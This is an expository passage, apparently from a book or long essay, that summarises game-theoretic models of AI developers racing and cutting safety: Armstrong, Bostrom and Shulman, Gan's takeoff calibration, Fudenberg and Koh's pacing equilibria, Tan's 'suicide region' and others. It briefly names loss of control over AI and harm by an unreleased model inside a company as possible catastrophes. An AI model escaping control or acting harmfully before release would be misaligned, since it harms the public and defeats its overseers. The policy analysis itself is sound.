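One way to slow a race is to reward second place more. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that scooped teams in structural biology receive 21 percent fewer citations, a substantial but not ruinous loss. The journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to penalize a paper because a rival published first. A smaller gap between first and second place gives teams less reason to rush, though possibly also less reason to work hard.

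Structural biologists once had a stronger rule. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. Hill and Stein think this rule suited the work. Growing a crystal takes luck, so it helps to have several teams trying. Once one succeeds, the rest is mostly patient work, and a rival adds little except pressure. But the rule was only a custom, and it broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Scientists now keep their projects secret.

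Ice hockey players had a similar problem with helmets. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, begins with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a stick. Players told *Newsweek* that a helmet might put them at a disadvantage and that opponents would laugh at them. One said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, then added, "But I don't—because the other guys don't." He said that if the league required helmets, everybody would wear one and nobody would mind. After the injury, Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling notes that television viewers could see he didn't.

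According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favoured compulsory helmets in secret ballots, though they skated without them when helmets were optional. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

This is consistent. Suppose a bare head lets a player see and hear slightly better. He gains an advantage if his opponents wear helmets, but if everybody goes bareheaded, the advantages cancel out and the players risk injury for no gain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the players need a rule that somebody enforces. If instead ridicule is the only obstacle, they are in an assurance game, and a helmet becomes easy to wear once most of the others have one. A rule helps here too, because it changes how people see a player in a helmet. Schelling points out that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that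 his league requires.

Sometimes a group can gain by restraining itself even if others refuse to join. In Schelling's example, a group of shipowners who pay for a lighthouse may find it worth the cost even though other ships use it free. But whalers who agree to limit their catch gain nothing if enough outsiders keep hunting freely, because the whales disappear anyway.

Schelling also warns that a rule that suits the competitors may not suit anybody else, since racketeers and monopolists have the same trouble keeping their members in line. Two bakers might vote in a secret ballot for a rule against cutting prices, and their customers would pay more, whereas hockey fans lose little when the players wear helmets. The old custom about crystals falls between these cases, because a team that had a protein to itself could take the time to do the work properly, but it could also dawdle while drug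 designers waited.

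## Models in which competing AI developers cut safety

A rushed AI system might do damage that nobody can repair, whereas a rushed protein structure may delay drug designers by a few years, but a later team can usually improve it. Several researchers have modelled AI development as a race in which coming first brings a large prize, a failure hurts everyone, and taking more care slows a developer down. In each of these models, rivals take less care than they would if they decided together.

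### How careful the leader can afford to be

Later researchers have extended a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also appeared as a journal article in 2016. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
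- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.
- A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

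Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*.
2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to that team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. So the second team overtakes if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

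The leader therefore chooses *d*/*e*, the highest safety level at which the other team has no reason to overtake. If *d*/*e* is more than 1, the leader takes every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. The leader would prefer to be safer, but its rival would then gain by overtaking it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 with enmity still at 0.5, the rival could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for letting the leader win.

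Two equally capable teams cut their safety to zero in a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers a standard because the others do or may. If enmity is 1 and both teams have a safety level of 0.1, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.05. A team that drops to 0.09 is certain to win, which raises its expected payoff to 0.09. The other team then drops to 0.08, and the cuts continue until disaster is certain. If both had taken every precaution, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5.

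Enmity measures how much a team loses when another team wins, so it is high whenever the winner takes nearly everything, even if the teams don't dislike each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a way to lower it. Firms would promise that whoever wins will give part of its profits to good causes, and the promise would take effect only if all of them signed. If the winner gives away half its profits, and the firms value the causes as much as their own profits, enmity falls by half. In the example with a lead of 0.2, that raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. The promise may be hard to enforce, however, because the winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

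### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know nobody's capability, when they know only their own, and when they know everybody's. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

**Chance of disaster**

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
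|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, but the reason depends on what the teams know. When capabilities are known, the danger comes from small leads. The best team's average lead over the second is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, because five teams are packed more closely into the same range. When no team knows any capabilities, including its own, a team that cuts safety faces the extra risk only if it wins. It wins half the time against one rival but only a fifth of the time against four, so with more rivals, cutting safety adds less to the risk it faces.

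Information can add to the danger by letting teams see when cutting safety would help them win. A team that doesn't know where it stands may cut safety without changing the result, because it would have won anyway or was too far behind. A team that knows it is weak knows it needs to take risks. If all teams know one another's capabilities, even two excellent teams will cut safety when they are closely matched.

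More information and more teams do not always raise the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 67 percent risk, compared with 78 percent if each knows only its own. When teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can lower the risk, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the same enmity and capabilities ranging up to 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

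In this model the highest score always wins, although research usually involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which the weaker side sometimes wins. States race for a dangerous military technology, which could be AI or a biological weapon. In a decisive race, a small lead in performance almost guarantees a win. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent at 5 and 98 percent at 20.

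Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. This knowledge leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit only in very decisive races, so in less decisive ones it is safer for states to know. In one case they computed, public knowledge became more dangerous than private knowledge at a decisiveness of 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

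The history of missiles shows that secrecy can add to danger. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. If the Americans had known this earlier, they would have had less reason to hurry. By contrast, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later.

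These cases, which Emery-Xu and colleagues offer as illustrations, are weak evidence for their model. The researchers knew how each race had ended when they chose it, and their model leaves out war, which is the main danger of a missile build-up.

In another version of the race, the eventual loser also carries out dangerous tests along the way. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, because the other side might cause the disaster anyway. So both take less care, and the risk is higher than when only the winner's safety matters.

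### Racing for a prize that nobody wants

Capabilities are fixed in these models, so a team can speed up only by cutting safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. If the same total budget is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

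Above a critical market size, the firms race even though each would expect to be better off if nobody built AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

In an invented example, three equally matched firms are racing, and there is a 40 percent chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If it does, every firm loses 20, including any that dropped out. If it doesn't, the winner gets 10. A firm in the race therefore has an expected payoff of (0.6 × 10)/3 − 0.4 × 20 = −6. If it drops out and the danger stays the same, its expected payoff is −8. So each firm stays in, although all of them would get 0 if they all stopped.

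The possible loss of 8 doesn't affect the choice, because the firm faces it either way. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a shared catastrophe likewise cancels out of each firm's decision about when to deploy AGI, so even an enormous cost doesn't deter any of them.

This reasoning holds only if a firm's withdrawal would barely change the danger. In the example, a firm that could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to below 30 percent by dropping out would do better to drop out, since it would then lose less than 6. The argument is therefore more convincing for the fifth-largest developer than for one whose departure would slow the whole field.

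In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes AGI less likely to be disastrous if the industry is below the critical size, but more likely if it is above. A plausible reason for the benefit in smaller industries is that firms that expect to gain from AGI want it to work, so they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

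The model also helps explain why executives might ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A firm may sincerely want a common rule because it would bind rivals too and relieve the pressure to keep up. But an executive who only wanted to look responsible could make the same request, so the request alone doesn't reveal the motive.

### Why Gan's developers race

These models show the direction of competition's effect. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate its size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models a takeoff period, in which AI speeds up AI research. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

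Three developers each divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes their models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each developer chooses one share for capability research for the whole period. If that share is 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI.

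Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to 1.39 over the 18 months, which corresponds to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Going more slowly exposes the world to dangerous models for longer, but it also lets safety researchers learn more before each more capable model arrives. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds, so delay reduces the total hazard unless developers are already going very slowly.

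A developer compares what it gains by arriving a month earlier with the hazard this adds.

1. People value money more if they get it sooner. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, so arriving a month earlier raises the value of what a developer expects by that much.
2. An earlier arrival also improves the developer's chance in the contest for commercial leadership. Gan sets this prize at three times the value of each developer's other business. If that business is worth 1, the prize is worth 3, and a developer with a one-in-three chance of winning expects 2 in all. A month's head start raises its chance by about 1.7 percentage points, worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of what it expects.
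3. Together, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent to the developer.
4. A catastrophe would destroy all three developers' stakes, but each developer's research causes only a third of the total hazard. So a developer deciding on its own speed takes into account a third of the hazard that would be added if all three sped up. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
5. A developer will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent, meaning 0.0825 off the total of 1.39.

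Under a common rule, all three developers move together, so none gains a head start, and the calculation includes all of the hazard. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the total hazard by as little as 0.25 percent. The middle rows of the table remove one cause of racing at a time. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula to the research share in its row.

| | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
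|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. This growth is why research can continue on 0.06 percent of computing power. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

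Safety requirements reduce risk more when combined with a limit on speed. When every developer must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, racing developers respond by raising the share they put into research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. For this reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

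The common rule in this model is the one that would be best for the developers. It doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, or for what customers would lose by waiting longer for better AI. Developers who agree to slow down also protect outsiders, unlike bakers who agree on a high price. But someone with an illness that better AI could cure might reasonably object to waiting 69 months.

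### One developer's restraint and open publication

If one developer alone cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. The rivals slow a little because each now has an almost even chance of winning, so a month's head start raises its expected payoff by about 2.3 percent rather than 2.5 percent. If the prize were smaller, they might speed up.

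Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's restraint. In their model, if one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all may end up better off. In both models, a developer has some reason to restrain itself, but in Gan's the public still faces a risk of more than one in two.

In both models, adding developers usually makes the race worse. In Gan's calibration, two developers put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four developers put in 95 percent, the most they can, and face an 81 percent chance. This comparison assumes that four developers together are no more dangerous than two going at the same speed. If each new developer adds its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan computed, which go up to five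 developers.

Gan finds that complete openness would slow developers to the same pace as a common rule. If every developer immediately published every finding about capabilities, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because each developer's research would advance everyone equally and add to a danger everyone shares. Each developer would therefore weigh the gain and the danger in the same proportion as under a common rule.

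Real publication would fall short of this. A developer that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and it could withhold its best ideas. Foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, could also read the findings.

Partial openness might be worse than secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that published its findings once and then returned to secrecy would lose its lead, and evenly matched teams take no precautions. In Gan's model, publication works because it never stops, so nobody can win by hurrying. Gan's model therefore supports a permanent rule about sharing findings but gives little support to an occasional release.

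### How much Gan's numbers depend on his assumptions

Gan takes several of his most important inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These inputs include the 18 months, the 75 percent, the number of companies and a 40 percent risk under strict regulation. The group introduced them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

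He also infers, rather than measures, how strongly a head start affects who wins. He assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then calculates how strong the contest must be for them to choose that share. Discounting and the hazard externality together would lead a developer to refuse a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by less than 0.75 percent. But at a research share of 50 percent, a month's delay would cut the hazard by about 8.25 percent. The contest is the only other force in the model, so he attributes the remaining 7.5 percentage points to it.

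Fitting the model this way partly assumes Gan's conclusion that the contest explains most of the danger. Developers might instead hurry because their leaders doubt the danger or because their investors want quick growth, but in the fitted model that haste would still count as an effect of the contest. Gan acknowledges that the choice of target largely determines the contest's share of the 8.25 percent.

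The contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. A common rule removes both and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction, while removing it second accounts for only 39 percent. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives every reason to hurry three times as much weight.

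The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average. If that chance is below about 11.8 percent, developers would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. Typical estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, but they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, which would presumably be riskier. The fitting also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months.

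Across the cases Gan reports, racing is faster and more dangerous than following a common rule, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The figures of 18 and 69 months describe one invented scenario and do not forecast what real developers would do.

### Whether safety really costs speed

All of these models assume that speed and safety trade off. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, money spent on speed can't be spent on safety. In Gan's model, safety researchers need time, and a slower race gives them more of it. If they learned nothing from the extra time, developers would not slow down at all, whether racing or following a common rule, because delay would only mean living longer with dangerous AI models. Since all the models assume this tradeoff, their agreement can't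 confirm that it exists.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds, under different assumptions, that competition can raise spending on safety. In its example, several travel agencies use the same company's AI model in their chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice costs the agency money. Extra safety training prevents some of these mistakes without making the chatbot less useful, so it lowers the agency's costs and helps it take business from its rivals. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would be best for the agencies' combined profits. The company that supplies the model may still spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

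The travel agencies want to take business from one another as much as Gan's developers do. But their customers notice mistakes and the agency responsible bears the loss, so line 2 of the invisible-hand argument holds, and a competitor earns more by giving people what they want. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, for which line 2 is much less likely to hold. A customer can't easily tell whether a developer has reduced the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1, and the developer could not compensate everyone the disaster harmed. The same company may therefore compete to make its chatbot polite and accurate while cutting the tests that would reveal a catastrophic danger.

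Some safety work may also help a developer commercially. For example, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and easier to sell. A three-month delay for testing benefits a developer less, unless customers or regulators demand it. The racing models apply best to precautions like this delay, and they would exaggerate the danger if most of what makes AI safe were also good for business.

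These models also give rivals little opportunity to respond to each other over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once, and in Gan's, developers keep the same research share throughout the takeoff. Real developers can watch their competitors and change course every month, so they can reward rivals who show restraint and punish those who rush.

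## A model in which AI rivals hold back out of self-interest

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that care only about their own profits and can watch each other and change speed at any time. Whether they slow to a safe pace without a government making them depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. If it is dangerous enough, self-interest leads both firms to hold back. If it is somewhat less dangerous, they may either hold back or race.

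### How the model works

- Each firm has a capability, which it increases at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). At full speed it gains one unit a year.
- The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.
- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, whatever the firms do. It stands for the progress of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI.
- There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster happens at the hazard *h*, and it ends both firms' profits for good.
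- A firm's profit grows by a rate *a* for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a rate *b* for each unit of its rival's. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both earn more when they advance together.

Suppose both firms start on the threshold and earn 1 a year. If both race, their profits grow at the rate *a* − *b*. They discount future profits at the rate *r*, and the hazard *h* reduces their value further, so racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *a* + *b* + *h*) to each firm. If both pace, they stay on the threshold by advancing at speed *g*. Their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*a* − *b*), but they face no hazard, so pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

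With *r* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.15, racing is worth 1/0.25 = 4 and pacing is worth 1/0.2 = 5. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) = 0.1 to the growth rate of profits but also adds 0.15 to the hazard, so both firms are better off pacing.

### Why the firms may race anyway

Neither firm can bring about joint pacing alone. Suppose B always races. If A slows to the speed of the threshold, B still pushes the frontier above the threshold, so A faces the same hazard as when both race. A's profit also stops growing, because B's progress reduces it as much as A's own progress raises it. Slowing is worth only 1/(0.3 + 0.15) = 2.2 to A, while racing is worth 4. B is in the same position, so both firms racing is an equilibrium.

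Both firms pacing is also an equilibrium. Suppose each firm plans to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if the other speeds up. If one firm speeds up, its rival sees this and races too, so the first firm gets a payoff of 4 instead of 5. As in an assurance game, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

If the hazard is high enough, racing stops being an equilibrium. Suppose A has a lead over B and is on the threshold. Until B catches up, there is danger only if A moves above the threshold. If B races regardless, racing rather than pacing adds (1 − *g*)*a* = 0.2 to the growth rate of A's profit, so A races at a hazard of 0.15 but prefers to pace at 0.25 while its lead lasts.

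Fudenberg and Koh count a pair of plans as an equilibrium only if neither firm would want to change its plan in any situation, including one where it has pulled ahead. At a hazard of 0.25, if two tied firms always raced, neither would gain by slowing alone. But a firm that pulled ahead would not want to keep racing, so always racing is not an equilibrium. A firm can take advantage of this by pausing and letting its rival go ahead. The rival then has a reason to avoid disaster, which protects both firms.

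| Hazard | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 0.2 | Pacing only |

In the top row, the firms race because racing is worth more to them than pacing. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.7 to each firm and pacing is worth 5. A firm that always races gets at least 6.7 whatever its rival does, so greater trust between the firms would not slow them down.

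The middle row exists because of rivalry. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*b*, so if neither firm's progress hurt the other, the cutoffs would be the same and the firms would have nothing to coordinate.

Even firms that coordinate may not choose safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that if profits grow fast enough, the middle range also has equilibria in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing.

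### What makes restraint easier

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that stay on the threshold then give up less growth. In the table, the hazard stays at 0.15 and only the speed of the threshold varies.

| Speed of the threshold | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Racing and pacing |
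| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Pacing only |

These figures assume that the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily as the frontier moves further above the threshold. In that case, if the threshold advances almost as fast as the firms can race, the frontier stays close to it for a long time and the firms face little danger. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium however close the threshold's speed comes to the firms' own.

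Patience also helps if the hazard rises during the race, because the worst danger then comes late and firms that care more about the distant future have more reason to avoid it. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. Two firms that are already above the threshold have to pause until it rises to their level, and they remain in danger while they wait. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, waiting is better than racing only if it takes less than about a year. Firms further above the threshold keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started on it. The model therefore gives the most reason for hope when firms have not yet gone far beyond what is safe. Real developers do not know where the threshold is, and they may disagree about the hazard. A firm that thinks the hazard is 0.05 will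 race, and a tied rival that thinks it is 0.15 can do no better than race too.

### Hidden capabilities

The plan to pace unless the other firm speeds up works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies build models before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a new capability stays secret. The capability affects profits and danger only once the firm deploys it.

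Suppose the lag is one year and A secretly starts racing. B finds out a year later and starts racing too, but B's faster progress takes another year to reach the market. By then A has a lead of half a unit, which it keeps. In the example, cheating is worth 4 with no lag, 4.4 with a one-year lag and 5.4 with a five-year lag. Pacing is worth 5, so the firms can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than about 3.1 years.

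At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of at most about six months. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out.

An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, which assesses the risks of frontier AI models. This version of their model leaves out any harm an AI model might do inside the company before release.

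Emery-Xu and colleagues are less positive about openness in very decisive races, where knowing that a rival is close encourages a state to cut back on safety. Unlike the states in their model, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other's moves over time, so information also lets them enforce restraint.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that can each stop only permanently and that learn of each other's stop after a delay. If the delay is long, racing forever can be an equilibrium. If it is short, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they go somewhat further than they would if they learned of a stop instantly.

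The firms may also fear that a rival will never stop, whatever the danger. In the paper's main numerical example, one year of racing has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster. Suppose each firm thinks there is only one chance in ten that the other is willing to stop at all. The paper's formulas then give these results:

- With an average delay of two years, the firms may both stop at once or may race until disaster. Stopping together is possible because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous.
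- With a delay of 15 months, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. Waiting for proof is now safe enough to be tempting, so neither firm stops.
- With a delay of nine months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A firm can afford to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon find out and follow.

So little trust is enough only because the technology in this example is so dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh begin the paper with remarks made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These answers fit a model in which racing and pacing are both equilibria, but also a prisoner's dilemma, in which a pause would need enforcement.

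### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first posted in December 2025, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, two players, either states or companies, are close to deploying AGI. Suppose deployment costs 2 and has an even chance of going well. If it goes well, whoever deploys first gets 20 and the other gets nothing. If it goes badly, each player loses 30.

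A player's expected payoff is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 − 2 = −7 from deploying first and −0.5 × 30 = −15 from letting the rival deploy. So each player hurries to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. If each player would lose 300 in a disaster instead of 30, the payoffs are −142 and −150. Deploying first is still better by 8, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever player deploys.

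Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster is 30, a player will deploy first for any prize above 4, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 34. If the loss is 300, the second threshold rises to 304 and the first stays at 4, so a worse disaster widens the region.

The loss cancels out because Tan assumes that a player who waits has "no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". Even a modest effect on that likelihood makes the size of the loss matter again. Suppose waiting lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to 40 percent, perhaps because the rival feels less pressure and tests for longer. If the loss from a disaster is 30, waiting is worth −12 and deploying is worth −7, so the player still deploys. If the loss is 300, waiting is worth −120 and deploying is worth −142, so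 the player waits. The choice changes when the loss reaches 80.

This assumption separates Tan's result from Fudenberg and Koh's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the danger directly, and a tied firm can lower it by not speeding up if its rival does the same. If the rival always races, the tied firm's restraint changes nothing, so the firm races too, as Tan's players do.

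Tan makes a similar contrast with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can usually expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to refrain. Barrett finds the same kind of restraint in climate policy. No country can avert a climate catastrophe alone, but if avoiding it is valuable enough, doing so together can be an equilibrium, because the threat of catastrophe gives each country a reason to keep to the agreement.

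A player may also think that holding back makes a disaster more likely. Suppose it believes its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of going well and its rival's only 50 percent. If a disaster has a payoff of −300, deploying first is now better by 40 instead of 8, and this advantage grows as the disaster gets worse. So the players who worry most about disaster may be in the greatest hurry. Both players may believe their own AGI is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

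The two models also differ on how a smaller accident would affect the race. Tan argues that it would not slow the race if it only convinced the players that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.05 to 0.15 would make pacing possible, and if it raised their estimate to 0.25, racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

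Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. In the example where the loss from a disaster is 30, giving the second player about 47 percent of the prize would remove the suicide region. Tan also suggests a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To remove the region completely, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could put up a deposit that large if the disaster were global ruin, but a smaller one would still discourage some deployments.

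### When only one side wants to pause

How bad a disaster would be also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states that each choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, while one that pauses may still win and would then cause none. So when a disaster would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, both states pause out of self-interest.

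At lower costs, closely matched states race or face an assurance game. When one state is clearly ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind may race because that is its only chance of overtaking. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm behind also races, but only until it catches up, and this adds no danger because the leader still sets the frontier. Their result may be too hopeful if a lagging developer can jump ahead by cutting safety.

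Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because experts and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as very harmful. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their evidence is mostly open letters and polls, which show that concern is widespread but reveal less about how governments weigh a disaster against losing the race.

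### Safe enough for the firms

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count a disaster only as the loss of their own future profits. If the hazard in their example is 0.09, just below the lower cutoff, racing is worth 5.26 to each firm and pacing is worth 5, so both prefer to race. Racing gains each firm about 5 percent and carries a 59 percent chance of disaster within ten years. The firms' calculation leaves out any deaths among people who have no stake in either firm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of this wider harm.

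The model also leaves out what customers would gain from faster progress, so we cannot use it to find the best speed for society. But few people would accept a 59 percent chance of such a disaster to make two companies 5 percent more valuable. At this level of hazard, better monitoring and more trust would not help, because the firms would reject a common rule even if they were certain both would obey it.

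## Experiments with people and language models in competition

Models of AI races assume that developers will cut safety whenever it benefits them. Experimenters can test whether competition changes how people behave by giving some participants a rival and others none. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported that more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave mixed results.

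### Forty-five experiments on one question

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much an experiment's design changes the answer to whether competition affects moral behaviour. They invited research teams to each design an online experiment on the question. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organizers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those went ahead. In January 2022 they randomly divided 18,123 people among the experiments, about 400 to each. In every experiment, one group competed and the other did not.

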